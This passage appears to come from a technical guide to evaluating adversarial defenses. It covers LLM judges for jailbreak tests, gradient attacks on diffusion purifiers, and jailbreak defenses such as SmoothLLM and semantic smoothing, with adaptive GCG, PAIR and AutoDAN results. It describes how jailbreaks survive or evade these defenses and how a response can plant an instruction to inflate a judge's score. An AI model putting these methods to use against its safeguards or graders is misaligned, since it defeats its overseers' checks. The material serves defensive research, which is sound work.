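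Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts repeatable, but the judge can still be wrong every time. Counting a saved response as harmful only if the judge labels it harmful ten times filters out the judge's random errors. Requiring ten harmful responses would instead measure how reliably a jailbreak works, and would exclude jailbreaks that succeed only occasionally, even when the attacker needs only one harmful response.

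### Keeping the attack from exploiting the judge

An attack that uses a judge's score to improve its prompts may raise that score without getting a harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues tracked several attacks as they progressed and found that the responses did not consistently become more harmful. The tester should therefore use one judge to guide the attack and a different one, whose output the attack never receives, for the final score. Two judges from the same model family may share weaknesses, so people still need to check the responses scored as successes.

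The response can also manipulate the judge, for example by including an instruction to give a high score. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 such attacks on language models that grade translations, code and answers to exam questions. Many succeeded, and the results depended heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions. The defense that blocked the most attacks also made the judge noticeably worse at ordinary grading. These tests did not involve jailbreaks, but an attacker who controls a model's prompt can often influence what the judge reads.

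Under Clearpane's claim, two people make the final decision. This avoids most of these problems but creates a lot of work, because a full test of 200 requests with 500 queries each produces 100,000 answers. A model judge can select the ones worth reading. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would pass on about 1,000 harmless answers along with the harmful ones it catches, and the two people could read them all in a few days. They can skip a request's remaining answers once they confirm one success, and they can stop at 21 broken requests, because that many refutes the claim.

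If they confirm fewer than 21, they also have to consider what the judge missed. Reading 300 random unflagged answers and finding nothing harmful would show, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of the unflagged answers are harmful, but that could still be almost 1,000 missed successes. It would be better to lower the judge's threshold and read the newly flagged answers for each unbroken request, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

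## Evaluating diffusion purification of images

Published figures for DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 range from 17% to 81%, all at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The defense was nearly the same each time, but the groups that tested it differed in how they computed gradients, which attack they ran and how they scored repeated runs.

### From the attacked image to the label

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues add DiffPure's Gaussian noise $\eta$ up to timestep 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000. With the noise schedule that Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, give for these models, and with pixel values running from −1 to 1, the noising formula becomes

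$$x_{100} \approx 0.95\,x_{adv} + 0.32\,\eta.$$

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each pixel by at most 0.06 on this scale, which is about a fifth of the typical noise in a pixel.

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps. Writing time as a fraction of the full schedule, each step of size $h = 0.001$ computes

$$x_{t-h} = x_t + \tfrac{h}{2}\,\beta(t)\left[x_t + 2\,s_\theta(x_t,t)\right] + \sqrt{h\,\beta(t)}\;\xi.$$

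Here $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the noising process adds noise at time $t$, and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, the direction that most quickly makes a noisy image more probable. The WideResNet-28-10 classifier labels the purified images with a clean accuracy of 89.0%.

Nie and colleagues chose the noise level by experiment. As they added more noise, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. But the best level depends on the attack used to find it. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a faster version of DiffPure against a stronger attack. Increasing the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%. A developer who tunes the noise against a weak attack may therefore add too little.

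### Four ways to compute the gradient

Differentiating through the denoising steps normally requires storing the score network's internal values from every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB, but DiffPure runs 100.

**The identity approximation** avoids the problem by ignoring the purifier on the backward pass, as in the simplest form of BPDA. It works badly for diffusion purifiers because they shrink some changes much more than others. Shrinking all changes equally would do no harm, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Suppose the classifier is three times as sensitive to a fine texture as to a faint change in shape, but the purifier keeps 5% of the texture and 60% of the shape change. After purification, the texture has a relative effect of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 and the shape change 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, but the identity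 gradient still gives the texture three times the weight.

**The adjoint method**, which Nie and colleagues used, solves a second differential equation that carries the gradient back from the purified image to the noisy one. It reconstructs the purification path as it goes, so it needs only constant memory. The gradient is exact only if the numerical solver makes no errors.

Lee and Kim's alternative is the **surrogate process**, in which the attacker computes gradients through a purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, then tests the attacked image on the full defense. The gradients are exact for the surrogate purifier, which differs slightly from the one in the defense.

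**Checkpointing** gives the gradient of the real purifier. It stores only the image at each step and discards the network's internal values. The backward pass then recomputes and differentiates one step at a time from the stored images, starting with the last step. A hundred CIFAR-10 images need only about 1.2 MB, so memory is no longer a problem, but the computer has to run the purifier's forward pass twice.

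Lee and Kim compared the first three methods on DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10.

| Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identity | 81.5% |
| Adjoint | 74.4% |
| Surrogate, 4 steps | 62.9% |
| Surrogate, 10 steps | 50.1% |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | 46.8% |

Another version of DiffPure denoises deterministically in only ten steps, few enough for ordinary differentiation. Its robust accuracy was 70.5% when the attack used the adjoint method, 36.0% with the exact gradient and 36.4% with a four-step surrogate. The adjoint method missed about half of the images that an attacker could break. The surrogate did almost as well as the exact gradient here, but four steps are far too few for the standard, randomized DiffPure (see the table).

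### From 71.29% to 45.83%

The best-known sequence of results for DiffPure uses the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier. All three groups attacked 512 test images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which limits the change to each pixel value.

| Test | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps of 20 draws | 51.13% |
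| Li and colleagues | Exact, with checkpointing | PGD, 200 steps of 20 draws | 45.83% |

Other papers quote Nie and colleagues' 70.64% and Lee and Kim's 46.84% for the same defense, but both results use the smaller WideResNet-28-10. Comparing 71.29% with 46.84% would therefore overstate the effect of the surrogate by about four points. Nie and colleagues also report 78.58% under a different threat model, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

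Lee and Kim changed both the gradient and the attack. Their results for the smaller classifier, together with Nie and colleagues' original figure, cover all four combinations of gradient and attack.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Surrogate | 63.6% | 46.8% |

The drop came from the two changes together. PGD did no better than AutoAttack with the adjoint's gradients, and AutoAttack made poor use of the better gradients. The fault that Liu and colleagues found in AutoAttack's mode for random defenses probably explains part of AutoAttack's poor performance.

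The main known difference between the attacks that left 51.13% and 45.83% is the exact gradient. Both used 20 draws, so more averaging does not explain the fall. Li and colleagues got 45.64% when they doubled the draws to 40, and 46.16% with 400 steps. Exact gradients are not enough on their own. Li and colleagues list an earlier test with checkpointing that left 53.52%, which they attribute to too few steps or draws.

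The 5.3-point gap is also less certain than it looks, because with 512 images the standard error of each accuracy is about 2.2 points. The papers' smaller margins, around one point, come from repeating the attack and don't include the variation due to the choice of images.

Li and colleagues' attack runs the score network 400,000 times per image (200 steps × 20 draws × 100 denoising steps). Lee and Kim's surrogate uses a fifth as many, so it is sensible to develop an attack with the surrogate before a final run with exact gradients.

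### Guidance in GDMP

GDMP, another purifier from 2022, runs a shorter purification four times, with 36 noising and 36 denoising steps in each round. Repeated purification could erase the object in the picture, so GDMP adds guidance. At each denoising step, it shifts the average of the next image from $\mu$ to

$$\mu - s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} D(x_t, x_{adv,t}),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the current image and an equally noisy copy of the input, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. The shift pulls the result back toward the input.

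Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 without guidance and with two measures of distance: mean squared error and SSIM, which compares local structure.

| Guidance | No attack | Identity gradient | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance removes much of the robustness under the surrogate attack, presumably because pulling the purified image toward an attacked input also restores the attacker's changes. An attack that uses the identity gradient does not reveal this loss. The version with the best clean accuracy was the easiest to break.

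### Errors in earlier attack code

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the second run of each step repeats the first. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024; NeurIPS 2025) found that earlier attack code often did not meet this condition or left out part of the gradient. They measured the size of each error on a CIFAR-10 image.

| Problem | Size of the error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
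| Averaging over only 10 to 20 draws | Gradients vary between repeats, with little improvement beyond about 64 draws | Purify up to 128 copies at once |
| Rounding the time differently on the two passes | About 100% of the correct gradient at DiffPure's setting | Store the time in the same format on both passes |
| Not reproducing the computer's calculations exactly | Less than 0.01% for DiffPure | Replay the same noise and force deterministic calculations |
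| Leaving out the gradient through the guidance | More than 10,000 times the correct gradient for GDMP | Add the missing path, including second derivatives |
| Using states from a fine-step purifier in a coarse-step gradient | About 100% of the correct gradient in DiffHammer's setup | Use the same steps on both passes |

The rounding error is easy to overlook. A popular library for solving these equations converts the time to another number format, so the score network receives slightly different times on the two passes, and the differences build up over 100 steps. Kassis and colleagues take the 100% error to mean that the faulty gradient is almost at right angles to the correct one, but a faulty gradient close to zero would give the same figure. They also infer that several earlier groups made the rounding error, based on the library those groups probably used.

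They checked their code by comparing every recomputed image with the one stored during the forward pass and requiring an exact match. Any tester who uses checkpointing can run the same check.

With these repairs, a single-run test of DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10 gave an accuracy of 48.05%, compared with the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues found using exact gradients and AutoAttack. Lee and Kim's surrogate had already lowered accuracy to 46.84%. Kassis and colleagues used ten attack steps with 128 draws each, so their attack needed fewer gradient computations. Their repairs matter most for the groups whose code had the errors, and don't by themselves explain how DiffPure's accuracy could fall to 17%.

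### Worst-case and majority-vote results

That lower figure depends on a stricter score. Kassis and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-70-16 classifier on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using up to 100 steps of AutoAttack. After each step, they scored ten purified copies of the current image, and they stopped once the attack succeeded. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19% in the worst case and 39.45% by majority vote. GDMP's figures were 7.03% and 16.8%.

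The 17.19% is the share of images that survived when the attack could try ten fresh purifications after each of 100 steps, or up to 1,000 in all. It does not measure how many finished images survive ten submissions. This test suits a spam filter, where an attacker can submit altered versions indefinitely, but it is too harsh for a login system that locks an account after ten failures.

Early stopping also makes an attack more likely to succeed against the vote, because an attack that would rarely win a single vote of ten copies gets up to 100 tries. Kassis and colleagues' test with different numbers of copies suggests that using more copies per vote reduces this effect.

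| Copies per check | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, vote | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 17.6% | 47.7% | 5.5% | 32.8% |

With 128 copies, the vote rarely misclassifies an image by chance unless the image fools nearly half of the runs. DiffPure did better with 128 copies than with ten, even though the attack on 128 copies averaged its gradients over more draws. Voting therefore does provide protection at this budget, though the defense still fails on more than half of the images. Purifying 128 copies of one small image took 26.5 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for one copy.

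On ImageNet at 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 44.4% for DiffPure with the WideResNet-50-2 classifier. Kassis and colleagues found 12.1% in the worst case over eight copies and 29.7% by majority vote.

Kassis and colleagues also reran Liu and colleagues' corrected version of AutoAttack and got 30.9% for DiffPure, compared with 56.3% in the original. Some of the 25-point gap could come from differences in scoring. Kassis and colleagues counted an image as broken if any of 20 final runs failed, whereas Liu and colleagues used 20 runs to choose the image that failed most often.

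### DiffAttack and DiffHammer

DiffAttack and DiffHammer are attacks designed specifically for diffusion purifiers. DiffAttack adds a loss at each denoising step to push the image off its normal purification path. DiffHammer is based on the assumption that an attack can break only some of the random paths, and it is designed to ignore the misleading gradients from the rest.

Kassis and colleagues argue that neither addition helps once the gradients are correct. DiffAttack reported 46.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure, almost 24 points below the ordinary AutoAttack result, which was obtained with the adjoint method. With repaired gradients, plain AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to 48.05%, so most of DiffAttack's apparent advantage came from a weak baseline. Kassis and colleagues then rebuilt both attacks with their own gradient code.

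| Attack | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, vote | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity gradient | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Exact gradient | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack, repaired | 15.6% | 39.5% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| DiffHammer, repaired | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

The DiffHammer paper reported that DiffPure kept a worst-case robust accuracy of 36.9% under an exact-gradient attack, which is higher than the 32.8% that Kassis and colleagues got with the identity gradient. An exact gradient should not produce a weaker attack than a crude approximation, so this result suggests an error in how the gradient was computed. The DiffHammer attack itself left 22.7%, and correcting its gradients cut that by more than half.

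The table does not fully support the claim that the additions are useless. On the worst-case measure, DiffHammer broke about 18 more of the 256 DiffPure images than the plain attack did. Kassis and colleagues dismiss such differences as noise, but this one is a little over two standard errors if the two results are independent. Against GDMP with voting, DiffHammer did clearly worse than the plain attack. DiffAttack did slightly better than the plain attack on GDMP but much worse on one ImageNet classifier, where robust accuracy under voting was 42.2% against DiffAttack and 32.8% against the plain attack. A tester should start with the plain attack and exact gradients, then also run DiffHammer if the attacker needs only one success.

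### A low-frequency attack with a perceptual limit

Ordinary PGD can change each pixel almost independently of its neighbors, and random noise hides such changes well. A change shared by a whole patch is harder to hide, because averaging over the patch reduces the noise but not the change. Averaging over 25 pixels cuts DiffPure's noise from 0.32 to 0.064, which is about the size of the attacker's budget.

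Kassis and colleagues built an attack around such low-frequency changes. It passes the altered image through a series of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. The attack learns separate weights for every pixel, along with a direct change to the image that the filters then smooth out. It minimizes

$$\ell(x') + c\,\max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') - 0.05,\; 0\right),$$

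where $\ell$ is low when the defended model misclassifies the attacked image $x'$. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them, and $c$ is a large penalty for exceeding the limit of 0.05.

Under majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.73% with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one. The other eight combinations of purifier, classifier and dataset had accuracies between 0% and 0.39%. Each vote used 128 copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

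The low-frequency attack does not limit how much a single pixel may change, so these results are not comparable with those at 8/255 and can't refute a claim that covers only $\ell_\infty$ changes. But Nie and colleagues also presented DiffPure as a defense against unseen kinds of attack, and the results are strong evidence against that claim. Their evidence for it included 55.0% accuracy under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of recoloring them.

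The visibility of the changes is less certain. Kassis and colleagues took the limit of 0.05 from earlier research on attacks against watermarks and image matching. They show examples but did not test whether people notice the changes. They did reject StAdv in their own comparison because it visibly damaged the ImageNet pictures, although it also broke every system under voting.

### MimicDiffusion's missing gradient

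MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising, so in principle the attacker's changes never enter the purified image directly. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10.

In this design, the input affects the label only through the guidance, which is itself a gradient. An attacker must therefore differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do unless the programmer requests it. According to Kassis and colleagues, the developers' attack lacked a meaningful gradient. When Kassis and colleagues restored it, accuracy fell to 2.73%.

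The two figures are scored differently. The 2.73% counts only images that were classified correctly after all 128 purifications at every step of the attack. By majority vote over 128 copies, the accuracy was 25.78%, which better indicates how much of the defense's reported robustness came from the missing gradient. MimicDiffusion also did worse than DiffPure, which reached 47.7% with a vote of the same size, although with the larger classifier. An attack allowed to change the image without limit would probably have exposed the problem before publication.

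### Do purified images return to the natural distribution?

The usual explanation for why diffusion purification should work is that noise makes attacked images indistinguishable from clean ones, and denoising then turns the result into a natural image, which the classifier can handle. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a purifier that amplifies the noise, similarly states that, with a well-trained diffusion model, noising eliminates the perturbation and the purified images come from the true data distribution.

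The theorem behind the first part is weaker than that. Nie and colleagues write $p_t$ and $q_t$ for the distributions of clean and attacked images after noising to time $t$, and prove that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when two distributions are identical. The theorem guarantees that adding noise never increases this divergence, but it doesn't establish how close the distributions are by timestep 100.

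A rough calculation suggests that the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images can still be far apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the attacker changes each by the full 0.06, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about 3.3 after noising. The noise is much longer, but it is spread over 3,072 directions, and its standard deviation along the direction of the perturbation is only 0.32. The attack therefore shifts the image by about ten standard deviations. Someone who had the clean original could almost always tell which noisy image came from the attack. The purifier doesn't have the original, but the noisy image still contains the information an attacker needs to influence the result.

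The second part assumes an ideal diffusion model. With one, the probability that an input $x$ becomes the purified image $u$ would be proportional to

$$p(u)\,\exp\left(-\frac{a\,\|u-x\|^2}{2(1-a)}\right),$$

where $p(u)$ is the probability of $u$ as a natural image and $a$ is about 0.9 at timestep 100. The result would be a natural image close to the input. Between two equally probable natural images, the purifier would favor the one nearer to the attacked input. Photographs of different objects usually differ by much more than 8/255 per pixel, so an attacker with this budget would have little room. Even so, a natural image can belong to the wrong class, and a larger budget would make such results easier to reach.

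A real score network only approximates this ideal. Developers train it on clean images with added noise, so its errors can be larger on attacked images with added noise, and an attacker with access to its gradient can search for inputs that increase those errors. Kassis and colleagues make this their central argument and present a theorem that an adaptive attack forces the purifier to produce adversarial images, although the attack never changes the network's weights. The proof mainly shows that averaging gradients over random purifications gives the gradient of the average result, which is the usual justification for EOT. The evidence that an attacker can have a large effect therefore comes from the experiments.

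Purification can even reduce robustness. Lee and Kim put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier that had 69.0% robust accuracy on its own. Robust accuracy fell to 58.2% with 100 noising steps and to 53.0% with 200. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved robustness, but they had used adjoint gradients.

### Later purifiers

Li and colleagues accept that noise leaves clean and attacked images too far apart, and retrain the diffusion model to close the gap. Their purifier, ADBM, learns from noisy images that still contain part of an adversarial perturbation $\delta$. Its training loss is

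$$E\left\|\eta + \frac{a_T\sqrt{1-a_t}}{(1-a_T)\sqrt{a_t}}\,\delta - \eta_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2,$$

where $T$ is the timestep at which noising stops and $\eta_\theta$ is the network's prediction. An ordinary diffusion model predicts only the noise $\eta$. ADBM also predicts a share of the attacker's perturbation, which shrinks to zero as denoising finishes. The retraining takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training and leaves the classifier unchanged.

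Li and colleagues tested ADBM with the attack that had cut DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure using the same fast denoising. Averaged over three types of perturbation budget, ADBM kept 53.5% and DiffPure 49.1%. The best adversarially trained model in their comparison kept 70.7% at 8/255 but averaged only 36.1%, because it did badly on types of attack that were not used in its training. ADBM therefore holds up better than that model across different types of attack, but improves only modestly on DiffPure.

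This test used exact gradients and enough steps and draws, which made it much better than the first tests of DiffPure and GDMP. It did not include worst-case scores or a vote over many copies, and DiffPure lost much more accuracy in a test that did. Li and colleagues also prove that ADBM removes perturbations perfectly if its training loss reaches zero. That loss is computed on perturbations from a three-step attack used in training, so the proof doesn't apply if an attacker finds different ones.

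Lee and Kim's own defense purifies each image eight times, adding less noise in the early rounds than in the later ones, and takes a vote over ten runs. With WideResNet-28-10, its accuracy was 55.8% at 8/255 under their strongest surrogate attack. The surrogate left out several of the eight rounds to save memory, and accuracy was as high as 62.7% under surrogates that used other rounds. An attack that used gradient checkpointing to include all eight rounds could well reduce accuracy further.

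In 2026 work on PurSAMERE, Hoang and colleagues allow the attacker to know the purifier's seed. The purifier is then deterministic for the attacker, who doesn't need EOT. The gradient can still be wrong, so the tester still needs to compare several gradients and try gradient-free attacks.

*NADD* attributes the limits of earlier purifiers to a trade-off between removing the perturbation and preserving the image. A better balance would help, but GDMP's results show that a change that improves clean accuracy can also give the attacker a new way to attack. Before claiming an improvement over DiffPure, the developer of any such purifier should attack both with exact gradients, using the same classifier, images, budget and number of copies. DiffBreak's public code can compute these gradients for standard designs, but someone has to extend it for any new purifier that adds another path from the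 input to the label.

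## Evaluating prompt perturbation and rewriting

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues published in 2023, applies the idea of randomized smoothing to prompts. It works in five steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change a share $q$ of the characters in each. A swap replaces randomly chosen characters, an insertion adds a random character after each chosen one, and a patch replaces one continuous stretch.
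2. Send each altered copy $Q_j$ to the model.
3. Have the judge $JB$ mark each response 1 (objectionable) or 0.
4. Set the verdict $V$ to 1 if $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j JB(LLM(Q_j)) > \frac{1}{2}$, and to 0 otherwise.
5. Return a randomly chosen response whose mark equals $V$.

A tie counts as harmless. The edits cover the whole prompt because the defense can't detect whether a prompt contains an attack or where it is.

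The idea came from an observation about GCG, an attack that appends an optimized suffix to a forbidden request. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. When Robey and colleagues changed 10% of the characters in the suffixes, the attack success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of edit. (They name insertions and patches in the text, but swaps in a figure caption.) GCG had optimized these suffixes against the undefended models, so the optimization did not favor suffixes that still work after some characters are changed.

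The figure may also overstate how safe a single altered copy is, because an appendix suggests the figure came from SmoothLLM's vote. With two copies and 10% swaps, the attack succeeded on 13.9% of requests to Vicuna. A two-copy vote fails only if both copies fail, so a single copy must fail at least that often. Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes. A heavily altered prompt can make the model complain about "unrelated words and symbols", and a judge that looks for refusal phrases counts that complaint as a jailbreak.

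### Deriving the success probability

Robey and colleagues call a suffix $k$-unstable if it fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Suppose that a prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and that SmoothLLM swaps $M = \lfloor qm \rfloor$ characters. The number of swaps that land in the suffix then follows a hypergeometric distribution. A replacement drawn from an alphabet of $v$ characters matches the old character with probability $1/v$, in which case nothing changes. The probability that one copy is safe is therefore

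$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)} \frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}} \sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom{i}{\ell}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{v}\right)^{\ell}\left(\tfrac{1}{v}\right)^{i-\ell}.$$

(The published formula has $\binom{M}{i}$ where $\binom{m_S}{i}$ belongs. This looks like a slip, since the probabilities then don't add up to 1.) The vote succeeds if at least half of the copies are safe:

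$$P_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{N/2 \,\le\, s \,\le\, N}\frac{N!}{s!\,(N-s)!}\;\alpha^{s}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-s}$$

Here $s$ is the number of safe copies. In Robey and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix, and the alphabet had 100. With ten copies, the formulas give these results:

| Share changed | Characters swapped | Changes that break the suffix ($k$) | One copy is safe | The vote is safe |
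|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 10% | 16 | 5 | 99.2% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 16 | 12 | 9.6% | 0.1% |

The second row looks like a near-perfect defense. The third shows the result if the attacker finds a suffix that tolerates 11 changes. Most copies then fail, so the vote does worse than a single copy. The formula is correct for a given $k$, but it does not limit the $k$ an attacker can reach. It also assumes a sharp threshold, whereas a real suffix probably becomes gradually less reliable as its characters change.

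### Attacks that survive small edits

A readable jailbreak does not rely on a fragile suffix. For example, PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes prompts and revises them based on the target's replies, might place the request inside a story. Both people and capable language models can still follow a story with 5% of its letters wrong.

In Robey and colleagues' comparison, SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters in each copy. This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%, but cut PAIR's only from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable, did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG without running any extra copies. The filter did worse than SmoothLLM against PAIR on all four models tested, since PAIR's prompts read like ordinary English.

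SmoothLLM needs the model to tolerate typing errors well enough to understand ordinary prompts after the edits, but a model that can do this will also understand many readable attacks.

### Adaptive tests of SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues argue that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly because the defense isn't differentiable. They first considered averaging the loss over altered copies, as in EOT, but changing characters alters the number of tokens in a copy, so the gradients have different sizes and can't be averaged. They instead built a stand-in that changes random tokens of the suffix rather than characters, which keeps the length fixed. They ran GCG against the stand-in using the model's weights, then tested the resulting suffixes on the real defense with ten copies. These suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

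This is weak evidence of robustness. The stand-in leaves the request intact and alters whole tokens, so a suffix that still works after those changes may fail after a misspelling that splits one token into three. An attacker could also take GCG's shortlist of replacements from the undefended model and score each one on copies of the prompt altered by the real defense, without needing a gradient through the edits.

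Later tests used attacks that need no gradients. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, which shares four authors with the SmoothLLM paper, ran PAIR and AutoDAN against the defended models. AutoDAN refines handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm and needs the model's token probabilities. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR against SmoothLLM and their own rival defense. The table shows attack success rates, with the swap version of SmoothLLM in the first three rows.

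| Test | Attack | Target | No defense | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Smoothing* | PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 76% | 48% |
| *Semantic Smoothing* | AutoDAN | Vicuna-13B | 90% | 56% |
| *Semantic Smoothing* | PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% |
| Lin and colleagues | PAIR | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 60% |
| Lin and colleagues | PAIR | Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 28% |
| Lin and colleagues | PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 40% |

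Lin and colleagues were not involved in SmoothLLM, but they had an interest in its doing worse than their own method. Still, the two groups' results are similar. PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, uses few queries, so these figures provide little evidence about an attacker with thousands.

An odd result in *Semantic Smoothing* shows why a tester shouldn't rely on an adaptive attack alone. On Llama 2, PAIR prompts prepared against the undefended model succeeded 36% of the time against the swap version of SmoothLLM, while the adaptive PAIR attack succeeded only 4% of the time. An adaptive attacker can always replay old prompts, so its true success rate should be at least as high as the replay's. The attack success rate on the undefended model also differed between the two tests, at 86% in one and 16% in the other, so the tests probably used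 different prompts or PAIR settings. A tester should start the adaptive search from the prompts that worked in the replay and report the higher of the two success rates.

### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Jain and colleagues proposed paraphrasing and retokenization as simple baseline defenses in 2023. In paraphrasing, a second language model rewrites the prompt before the protected model sees it. Retokenization splits some words into smaller tokens than usual, which breaks up the exact token sequence that GCG optimized. It leaves the text unchanged, so there is little reason to expect it to protect against a readable jailbreak. Neither *Semantic Smoothing* nor Lin and colleagues included retokenization in their comparisons.

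Paraphrasing often translates a seemingly meaningless suffix into plain English instead of destroying it. *Semantic Smoothing* describes a manual check of 100 GCG prompts that Vicuna had paraphrased. In 83 of them, the suffix had become a recognizable instruction, such as a demand for a particular output format or programming language, and in the other 17 it had disappeared. In a separate test, people saw one of the model's answers and two paraphrased prompts, and picked the prompt behind the answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At least some apparently random suffixes therefore carry meaning that a faithful paraphrase preserves.

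On Vicuna, paraphrasing reduced the success rate of replayed GCG prompts from 100% to 20%. PAIR still succeeded 70% of the time when it attacked the paraphrasing system directly, compared with 76% without the defense. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) found a similar weakness with 300 fixed prompts from HarmBench. Paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 34.0% to 31.3%, a difference that chance could explain, and on Llama-3.1-8B from 21.7% to 13.7%. They didn't test paraphrasing against an adaptive attacker.

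### Semantic smoothing

Semantic smoothing keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the character edits with seven kinds of rewriting. A language model corrects the prompt's spelling, puts its verbs in the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates it into French, summarizes it, paraphrases it or converts it to a formatted document. A small policy network selects which operations to sample from for each prompt. It favors summarizing and reformatting, which change the prompt a lot, for suspicious prompts, and spelling and tense edits for ordinary ones.

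Summaries work best against PAIR because they can drop the fictional setting that makes the request seem acceptable. Summarizing alone held adaptive PAIR to a 38% success rate on Vicuna, but the model's accuracy at following detailed instructions fell from 46.8% to 29.1%. With the policy network, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and accuracy was 44.2%.

This comparison favors the policy network because *Semantic Smoothing* trained it on GCG prompts, PAIR prompts and tasks from the same instruction-following benchmark, though not on the same individual prompts. AutoDAN was not in the training data, so it is a better test of unfamiliar attacks. It succeeded 42% of the time against the full defense on Vicuna. Attackers can also target the policy network itself, because a jailbreak that it mistakes for an ordinary prompt will usually receive only light edits.

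### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues published a defense that combines the two approaches. It first damages each copy of the prompt with random character or word edits, then repairs it with one of the seven rewriting operations. The damage is meant to break the attack, and the repair gives the model normal text instead of gibberish. If the model answers most of the copies instead of refusing, the system answers the original prompt, so the attacker's exact wording still reaches the model.

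When a policy network chose the repairs, adaptive PAIR succeeded 22% of the time on Vicuna, 12% on Qwen2.5 and 16% on GPT-3.5, compared with 28%, 16% and 22% against semantic smoothing. The most damaging attack was a non-adaptive one, AutoDAN-Turbo, which automatically combines jailbreak strategies. Its prompts, prepared against the undefended models, succeeded 38% of the time on both Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Lin and colleagues limited their adaptive tests to PAIR, reasoning that only black-box attacks can adapt to a defense that isn't differentiable. AutoDAN-Turbo would have been a natural second choice for those tests.

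The word "guaranteed" in their title refers to a theorem about voting. If each copy independently leads to a refusal with probability $\alpha$, the vote refuses with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ whenever

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}.$$

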